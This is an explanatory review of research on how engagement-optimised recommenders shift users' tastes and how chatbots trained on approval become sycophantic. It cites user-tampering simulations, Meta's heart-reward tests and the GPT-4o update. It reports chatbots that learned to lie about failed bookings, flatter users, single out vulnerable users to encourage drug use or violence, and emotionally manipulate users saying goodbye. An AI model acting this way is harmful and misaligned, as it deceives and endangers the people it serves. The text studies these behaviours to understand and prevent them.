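### Is "addiction" the right word?

Economists usually mean two things by addiction: using something now increases later use, and people use it more than they planned to. Allcott and colleagues found evidence of both and concluded that many people are addicted to social media. Clinicians use a different standard. The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, in which people have difficulty controlling their gambling and continue despite harm. It has no diagnosis of social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define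 one. The World Health Organization lists a disorder for video games.

Allcott and colleagues argue that the clinical features of addiction correspond closely to habit formation and self-control problems. The clinical and economic definitions overlap, but the economic one has no minimum level of harm, so it includes someone who watches for ten minutes longer than planned each evening, partly out of habit. An average loss of 22 cents a day is hardly comparable to a gambling disorder, although the average may understate the losses of the most affected participants. The main estimate attributes 31 percent of *use* to self-control problems, which doesn't mean that 31 percent of users are addicted.

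Questionnaires can make addiction look more common than it is. In the 2020 survey, 84 percent of participants often or always experienced at least one sign that the researchers class as moderate addiction, and 41 percent at least one sign of severe addiction. But the moderate signs include checking one's phone immediately on waking, which over 70 percent did, perhaps only because they use it as an alarm clock. Losing sleep or repeatedly failing to cut down is more worrying. Most participants thought their phones made their lives better, while 19 percent thought they made them worse.

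Designers, and the courts now hearing claims about addictive apps, may find it more useful to ask which features are addictive. Allcott and colleagues propose calling a feature addictive if its users, choosing in advance, would rather not have it, and merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Both kinds lengthen sessions, as rises in *p* and *q* do in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. A service could begin to tell them apart by asking users each Sunday whether they want autoplay on for the coming week, and comparing their answers with how long they watch when it is on.

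## When the system changes what its users want

In the habit models, using an app makes people want more of it. A recommender can also change which kinds of content people want, because tastes depend partly on what people have seen. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them.

Suppose a user clicks on content B with probability 0.6, however often they see it. They click on content A with probability 0.3 for the first five showings and 0.9 afterwards. Over *n* showings, B earns 0.6*n* clicks. For *n* above five, A earns

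5 × 0.3 + 0.9(*n* − 5) = 0.9*n* − 3.

A and B get the same number of clicks over ten showings. Over five showings, B gets 3 clicks and A gets 1.5, but over 30 showings, A gets 24 and B gets 18. A policy that plans more than ten showings ahead therefore changes the user's taste, even though its reward counts only clicks. It does so whether A is jazz or a conspiracy theory. With an unlimited future and a discount factor *γ*, A has the higher discounted total if *γ*<sup>5</sup> is above 0.5, which means a *γ* above 0.87.

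### User tampering

The system can change a user's taste without having any record of it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical data on both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Taste is a hidden part of the user's state, but recommendations can change it, and it affects later clicks, which determine later rewards. A learning algorithm only has to find that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

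Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a policy exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a policy that makes a different recommendation in at least one situation if recommendations could not affect preferences. In the example above, that policy would show B.

They tested the idea with a Q-learning algorithm that recommends 30 posts to each simulated user, choosing each post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Their main assumption, based on studies of social media users, is that seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on posts from their own. The trained policy first inferred which way a user leaned. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and switched to mainly left-wing posts for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing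 users and didn't use a polarising strategy on the centrist.

An invented example shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post they see multiplies their click rate on left-wing posts by 1.1, up to a limit of 75 percent. If the system shows 30 posts and the first seven are right-wing, those seven get 0.7 clicks on average and raise the left-wing rate to its limit. The remaining 23 left-wing posts get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. Showing 30 left-wing posts would get 12.

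In the actual simulation, a simple rule earned about as much reward as the trained policy. It recommended the first ten posts at random and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising policy even though a safer one would have done about as well. However, ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so the simple rule probably benefited from some polarisation too.

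### Drift without planning

Tastes can also shift when a system optimises only for the next click. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user who clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*μ*</sup>), where *μ* is the user's interest in the item. Each click raises *μ* by *δ*, and each showing without a click lowers it by *δ*. With *δ* = 0.01, about 280 showings raise a click probability of 73 percent to 95 percent and lower one of 27 percent to 5 percent.

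In this model, a user's interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it started. This result assumes that reinforcement never wears off, which excludes users who get bored. The recommender affects only how fast interest drifts. In simulations, drift was fastest when the algorithm was given the items with the strongest reinforcement and always showed those, and slowest when recommendations were random. With a fixed catalogue, some items must be repeated indefinitely, so Jiang and colleagues suggest steadily adding new items and limiting how often a user sees each one.

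In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues study a recommender that learns a vector for each user and scores items by how well they match it. They assume that the user's taste is always slightly stronger than the system estimates. If an item has a score of 0.7, the system predicts a 67 percent chance that the user will like it, but the true chance for a moderately sensitive user is 83 percent. When the system raises its estimate, the user's taste strengthens again, so the two never settle. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the user's vector grows at every step as long as the items are varied enough.

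The theorem doesn't specify how fast tastes change, and the assumed gap shrinks quickly at high scores. At a score of 3, the gap is only about 0.002 percentage points, so a taste could almost stop changing without reaching an exact balance.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, by Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), examines a bandit algorithm that treats tastes as fixed while they are in fact moving. Each recommendation pulls the user's preference vector *ψ* towards the vector *w* of the item shown:

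*ψ* ← *ψ* + *β*(*w* − *ψ*).

The pull *β* weakens over time, as established tastes become harder to change. The algorithm recommends each item with a probability proportional to e<sup>*a* × predicted reward</sup>, so a larger *a* means less exploration. With two unrelated items, the long-run share *m* of showings that go to the first one satisfies

*m* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(2*m* − 1)</sup>).

If *a* is 2 or less, the only solution is an even split. If *a* is 3, the even split becomes unstable and the user ends up seeing one of the items 93 percent of the time. This is consistent with what Lankireddy and colleagues conclude more generally, that algorithms that explore less can polarise users. But the model gives people no underlying tastes to return to, so a varied feed also changes what they like. With *a* = 1, someone who starts out loving one item and disliking the other ends up equally fond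 of both.

The models are built on incompatible assumptions about how users react to the same post. A right-wing post pushes a left-wing user further left in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation but pulls them to the right under Lankireddy and colleagues' rule. To predict what a real recommender would do, a company would have to find out how its own users respond.

### Estimating shifts and penalising them

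Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning these responses from a service's logs:

1. Collect the lists of items that users saw and the items they chose.
2. Assume a rule that links preferences to choices. In the paper, the probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with its value to the user. If someone picks the first of two items 73 percent of the time, the inferred difference in value is 1, and if the figure later rises to 88 percent, the difference has grown to 2.
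3. Train a transformer to estimate each user's next preferences from their history, so that the rule correctly predicts their next choice.
4. Simulate a new recommender before launch. The model predicts a choice from the first list, adds it to the history, updates the preferences and repeats.

A company would still have to decide which shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues instead choose some "safe shifts" that they are prepared to trust and penalise departures from them. This creates a trust region within which the recommender can optimise. Their two reference points are the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The new objective adds the value of the recommended items under the user's actual, initial and random-feed preferences.

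The choice of reference point can reverse the decision. Suppose the opening example runs for 30 showings, with click probabilities treated as values. Judged by the user's initial preferences, A is worth 9 and B is worth 18. Adding the actual clicks, 24 for A and 18 for B, gives totals of 33 and 36, so the system chooses B. But a random feed would also show A about five times in the first ten requests, so the user would acquire the taste for A anyway. Judged by the preferences the user would have after a random feed, A is worth about 21 and B is still worth 18. The totals are then 45 and 36, so the system chooses A. If the values from both reference points are added to the clicks, A and B tie at 54.

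The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew:

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

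Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users' tastes so that their choices became more predictable. Judged by users' original preferences, what it showed them had almost no value. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30 percent. The penalised recommenders' higher sums are unsurprising, since they were trained to maximise that sum.

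The more useful test gave the method no access to the true preferences. A long-horizon recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users achieved a true sum of 15.52, close to the 16.05 above. The learned model overestimated the sum for unpenalised training, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly.

The researchers designed the simulation so that shifting users' preferences would increase the system's reward, and real users may be harder to model. The method also penalises good changes that fall outside the set of safe shifts. A user has left the trust region whether the recommender led them to love opera or to believe a conspiracy theory.

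### When influence is manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) separate four elements that definitions of manipulation draw on:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the system's reward in training.
- Intent: the system reliably behaves as if it were planning to have that influence. This doesn't require a mind. One sign would be that it adapts its behaviour to keep the influence when circumstances change.
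- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the person is worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, though they don't settle on a single definition. When people know about the influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if people agree to it and coercion if they don't.

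Education shows why incentive and intent aren't enough to make influence manipulative. A program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and students know this and normally benefit. A definition that counted all intentional influence as manipulation would include good teaching.

An acquired taste is harder to classify. Suppose A in the opening example is jazz, and a music app predicts clicks later if it now plays five tracks that the listener will mostly skip. If the listener had asked for help getting into jazz, playing the tracks would be a service. If the app played them without saying why, the influence would be covert, even though the listener knows in general that the app personalises its choices. If the tracks came up by chance while the app was exploring, there would be no intent.

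Whether the listener is harmed depends on which taste we use to judge. Jazz is a poor substitute for B by the old taste but the best thing on the app by the new one. Many users may also be glad of a change they would have refused in advance, or regret one they asked for.

### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would initially rate being shown conspiracy content at −100. Once he believes in it, he rates each further showing at +100. If a system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and positive from the third onwards. Recommenders trained on clicks over a long horizon work in a similar way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that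 moment.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious weakness in each:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at the time | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Ignores earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
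| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at the time, with no influence allowed | May leave almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

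Keeping to people's initial preferences can make them miserable, even though it may look safe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

Under unambiguous desirability, a policy must do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have. In the opening example, suppose inaction means keeping a feed that is half A and half B, and again treat click probabilities as values. This feed is worth 0.45 per showing by the old taste and 0.75 by the new one. Any policy that shows more A does worse by the old taste, and any policy that shows less A does worse by the new one, so only the existing half-and-half mix passes.

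Carroll and colleagues conclude that mathematics alone can't identify the right objective. If Bob instead dreaded exercise but came to love it, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would approve of the influence.

### Short horizons and real users

A short planning horizon rules out some slow forms of influence, but it can still favour clickbait, and in the feedback-loop models tastes drift without any planning. This matters because most deployed recommenders may have short horizons. YouTube's "long-term" rewards, for example, covered only 4 to 10 hours.

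Companies can also introduce a longer horizon through the way they select systems. Suppose one simple ranker happens to show mostly A and another mostly B. The B ranker wins a test of seven requests per user by about 4.2 clicks to 3.3, but the A ranker wins a test of 30 requests by 24 to 18. Neither ranker plans ahead, but a company that runs the longer test will launch the A ranker, which changes people's tastes. Longer tests are still useful for detecting delayed harm, such as that from Facebook's excess notifications.

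Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 now but lowers it by 1 on the next move. A learner that maximises only its immediate reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, because those that happened to cooperate scored higher and were copied.

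Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, assuming that seeing a topic always increases interest in it and that users return more often if they like what they see. Selecting the most accurate recommenders made users' interests drift faster and further. Because the assumptions already produce drift, the experiment shows only that selection can amplify it. They also tried moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This solved the problem in the simple game but worked poorly in the news recommender.

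Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could put similar pressure on real short-horizon systems. There is little direct evidence, partly because outside researchers rarely get access to these systems and companies have little reason to publish proof that they manipulated users. Jiang and colleagues cite conflicting studies on whether recommendations narrow what people see. In one film-rating dataset, both recommendations and viewing became less diverse over time, but several studies of online news found evidence against this effect.

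Kalimeris and colleagues ran a three-week experiment at Facebook on people for whom borderline nudity had made up more than 25 percent of recommended videos for a week. For about 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. They saw fewer of these videos than a control group of the same size, and their overall likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2 percent. The ranker had apparently been showing these people so much of this content that it reduced their engagement. But the experiment measured what people saw and did, so it can't establish whether the earlier feed had changed their tastes.

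Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to different recommenders for several months, then offering everyone the same set of items. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders would have changed what people wanted as well as what they saw. Researchers could also ask participants at the start which changes they would welcome, and at the end whether they approved of how they had changed.

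## Chatbots trained on user approval and retention

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, whereas a feed selects from items that other people have made. Training a chatbot to win approval or repeat visits can therefore change the content itself, including what it tells people about their plans and quarrels.

### From a thumbs-up to a reward signal

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a reward signal scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. In the notation used for feeds, the context *x* is the conversation so far and the action *a* is the reply.

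In ordinary preference training, paid annotators compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A reward model, which is a second network that gives each reply a score *r*, learns from their choices by minimising

−ln *σ*(*r*<sub>chosen</sub> − *r*<sub>rejected</sub>),

where *σ* is the formula that turns a total into a probability in logistic regression. A reply that scores 1 point higher than another should win 73 percent of comparisons.

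Users' feedback usually concerns one reply rather than a comparison between replies, so developers train a classifier similar to the click predictors described earlier. It estimates P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *a*), where *y* might record a thumbs-up, a heart, another message or a return visit. Most people never rate a reply, but the classifier can score every reply the model writes.

Training then maximises

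E[*r*(*x*, *a*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*<sub>0</sub>),

where KL measures how far the new policy *π* has moved from the starting policy *π*<sub>0</sub>, and *β* sets the penalty for moving. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its replies, and the reward model gives flattery 0.9 and everything else 0.5. With *β* = 0.4, the share of flattering replies rises to 23 percent. With *β* = 0.1, it rises to 86 percent.

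### Longer conversations and return visits

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was early to publish results from this kind of feedback. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages. With *K* = 2, a conversation with ten replies gives eight positive examples and two negative ones. They also labelled replies by whether the user had pressed a button to get a different one.

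Chai didn't fine-tune its chatbot on the resulting reward model. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In a 30-day test on new users, the company compared three reward models with having none:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
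| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains, so a service that had kept 10 percent of its users would keep about 13 percent with the best reward model. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points. Even so, the reward model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The chatbot was very small by today's standards, and the test didn't measure whether people were better off.

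Meta has since tried something similar on much larger models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. In week-long tests, seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much active users did with them. The largest gains were 8.8 and 19.4 percent respectively.

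Version 12 was the exception. In 70.7 percent of comparisons, Meta's reward model scored its reply higher than the previous version's, but use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. Training had improved the model's scores but not its appeal to users, as Goodhart's law predicts. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

### Training on hearts

Nie and colleagues also concluded that predicted thumbs-ups were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor gives flattery high scores.

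In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had already trained a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot give to about one reply in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million messages from randomly assigned users.

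| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies to someone who was still writing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions.

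Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predict retention. People whose share of replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. But a 28 percent increase in that share, from a base of 0.1 percent, is only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that would raise the odds of retention by only about 0.02 percent.

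### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined how far a chatbot might go to win approval. Because deploying a harmful chatbot would be unethical, they used simulated users and repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users who have a problem or a question.
2. Another language model estimates how each user would rate the replies.
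3. The best- and worst-rated conversations become positive and negative examples.
4. Fine-tuning makes replies like the positive examples more likely and replies like the negative ones less likely.

The fine-tuning method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single ratings without paired comparisons. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. It faced four kinds of conversation:

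| Setting | Why honest replies get lower ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The simulated user enjoys the harmful option and then gives better ratings | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
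| Political questions | The user wants agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot was initially almost entirely harmless in the therapy and booking settings, so the new training had to overcome its earlier safety training. It was already fairly sycophantic about politics, tending to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

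In a further therapy experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their messages, without being told outright that they were gullible. It encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

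An invented example shows why training on user approval favours encouraging only vulnerable users and giving everyone else honest advice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and they approve of encouragement 90 percent of the time and of honest advice 30 percent of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 20 percent of the time and of honest advice 80 percent of the time. Honest advice for everyone earns 790 approvals on average, encouragement for everyone earns 214, and encouraging only the vulnerable users earns 802. A company that switched from honest advice for everyone to this targeted approach would see what looks like a modest improvement in average approval, from 79.0 to 80.2 percent.

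### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original.

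The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a simple instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

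When the trained chatbot could reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The scratchpad reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so it is weak evidence of intent.

### How far the simulation applies

Language models simulated the user ratings, following instructions the researchers wrote, so the experiments show what a chatbot learns if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, but argue that this matters less given the 2 percent result, because a small minority of such users is enough for a chatbot to learn harmful behaviour.

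The conversations also had only one or two replies from the chatbot. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce noticeably more harm. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, so the effect isn't limited to one model. The largest of these had 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading chatbots.

More recent work gives further reasons for caution about simulated users. When *Lost in Simulation* (2026) told a simulated user to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of 18 test tasks moved to a different difficulty level. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated and human conversations over several turns. With humans, sycophancy on either side tended to increase it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so. A simulation may therefore miss a spiral of sycophancy that develops with real people.

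Meta's test with hearts comes closer to a replication, because it involved real users and varied only the reward. It confirmed that a chatbot will exploit whatever goes along with approval. But the chatbot learned to use needless goodbyes and excessive cheer rather than to lie or encourage drug use, and its training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The researchers didn't report checking for harm to a small group of vulnerable users.

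### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered people and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish a test of the ratings signal alone.

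Adding a thumbs signal to training can make a flattering reply score higher than a candid one. Suppose the candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while the flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs score with a weight of 0.2, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.90 to 0.88. With a weight of 0.3, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.97 to 0.95.

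OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and began the release on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

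The company said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates before launch, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

### Usage targets

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published later that year, describes more pressure to increase use than OpenAI's account did. It reports that the company's leaders began receiving puzzling emails in March from people having extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success. A candidate for the April update, known internally as HH, did best in A/B tests because people came back more often. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that HH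 was too sycophantic, but management overruled the team.

The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI lists usage patterns among what its A/B tests measure, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have shaped the training while return visits influenced which version was launched. Neither account describes return visits as a reward signal in training. But choosing between versions by return rate can favour the same behaviour that such a reward would, just as choosing between rankers did in the earlier example of changing tastes.

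The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often such crises happen or how many the chatbot caused.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) notes that in August 2025 OpenAI described plans to direct people to crisis lines and have staff review conversations that suggested a risk of physical harm. The company also added stricter safeguards to GPT-5, its next major model. In October, however, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT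 Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder says OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that month because people missed GPT-4o's friendliness.

### What sycophantic advice does to people

The best causal evidence of effects on users comes from experiments on advice about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three, with 2,405 people in total, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They also tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than other people did.

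A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues describes two of the experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought the narrator was wrong, and then read either a sycophantic or a more critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

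After the live conversations, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the others, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects of the written replies were larger, at 62 and 28 percent. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

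The trials measured people's intentions straight afterwards, so they can't show whether anyone later failed to apologise or returned to the chatbot. In the live conversations, it is also hard to know who was in the right.

Users may not notice when a chatbot manipulates them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of manipulative and neutral replies in 11 scenarios. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy and false claims of authority, but often took flattery for ordinary politeness. Some preferred a manipulative reply even after recognising the manipulation, because they found the reply comforting or convenient.

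### Companions, heavy use and delusions

Companies that run companion apps have a direct interest in prolonging conversations. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on a working paper by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that many such apps answered goodbyes with emotional manipulation. People then stayed longer and wrote more, with up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. The baseline is low, however, because most people stop soon after saying goodbye. For example, if they would otherwise send 0.2 more messages on average, 14 times as many is 2.8.

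OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab conducted two studies of ChatGPT use. According to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*, the first analysed more than 4 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. The second followed 981 people for four weeks as they used different versions of the chatbot. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so the link with loneliness may arise because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

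To study the most severe cases, Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used a language model to label the messages. More than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 percent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

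Conversations tended to continue much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write and receive them. The study has no comparison group, and its participants were included because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how unusual these rates of sycophancy are.

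People can depend on a chatbot and still benefit from it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. Many had drifted into this use from work or study tasks, and several had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. They valued immediate, non-judgemental support, but also described dependence and one-sided validation. Some kept using the chatbot despite these worries because they had no better alternative. A retention metric would not distinguish them from people who were glad to come back.

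### Engagement training and ordinary preference training

Few of these studies show that training for engagement *caused* the harm. Meta's test with hearts is the clearest exception, because the three chatbots differed only in the weight given to that signal. The extra cheerfulness and the goodbyes therefore came from rewarding approval. The goodbyes also show that rewarding approval can conflict with increasing time spent, since training that rewarded long conversations would not encourage a chatbot to end them early.

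Models can become sycophantic without being trained on an engagement metric. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research that found sycophancy in models trained on annotators' preferences, though some may come from the text on which models first train. Shi and colleagues describe work showing that training a model to be warmer makes it more sycophantic, especially when users express vulnerability. Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in 11 models from several companies, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developers don't fully disclose their reward signals, but return-rate targets alone are unlikely to explain such widespread sycophancy.

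The farewell tactics are harder to trace to a cause. A companion app might have learned them from engagement data, but a developer could also have asked for a clingy character, or the model could be imitating clingy characters in fiction. The chat logs of delusional users also don't establish why the chatbots behaved as they did.

User feedback adds a risk that annotators' ratings mostly lack. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge a reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. User feedback comes from the person in the conversation, which is how the simulated chatbot could single out 2 percent of users. The distinction is less clear when companies ask paid annotators which reply is more engaging, as Meta did for its AI characters, because the aim is still to increase use.

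## Field experiments on feeds ranked for engagement

Evidence about cause and effect is stronger for feeds than for chatbots, because researchers have changed the ranking for randomly chosen people. Most of these experiments compare a feed ordered by predicted engagement with a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Others keep the platform's ranking but move, hide or add certain kinds of post. Most of the experiments took place in the United States around elections, so they provide more evidence about political hostility than about compulsive use.

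### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users in February 2023, without changing what anyone saw on the site. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, which Twitter selected using a weighted sum of predicted actions. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

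The table shows how much higher the engagement-ranked tweets scored than the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If anger ratings were normally distributed, a difference of 0.47 SD would make the average engagement-ranked tweet angrier than 68 percent of the chronological ones.

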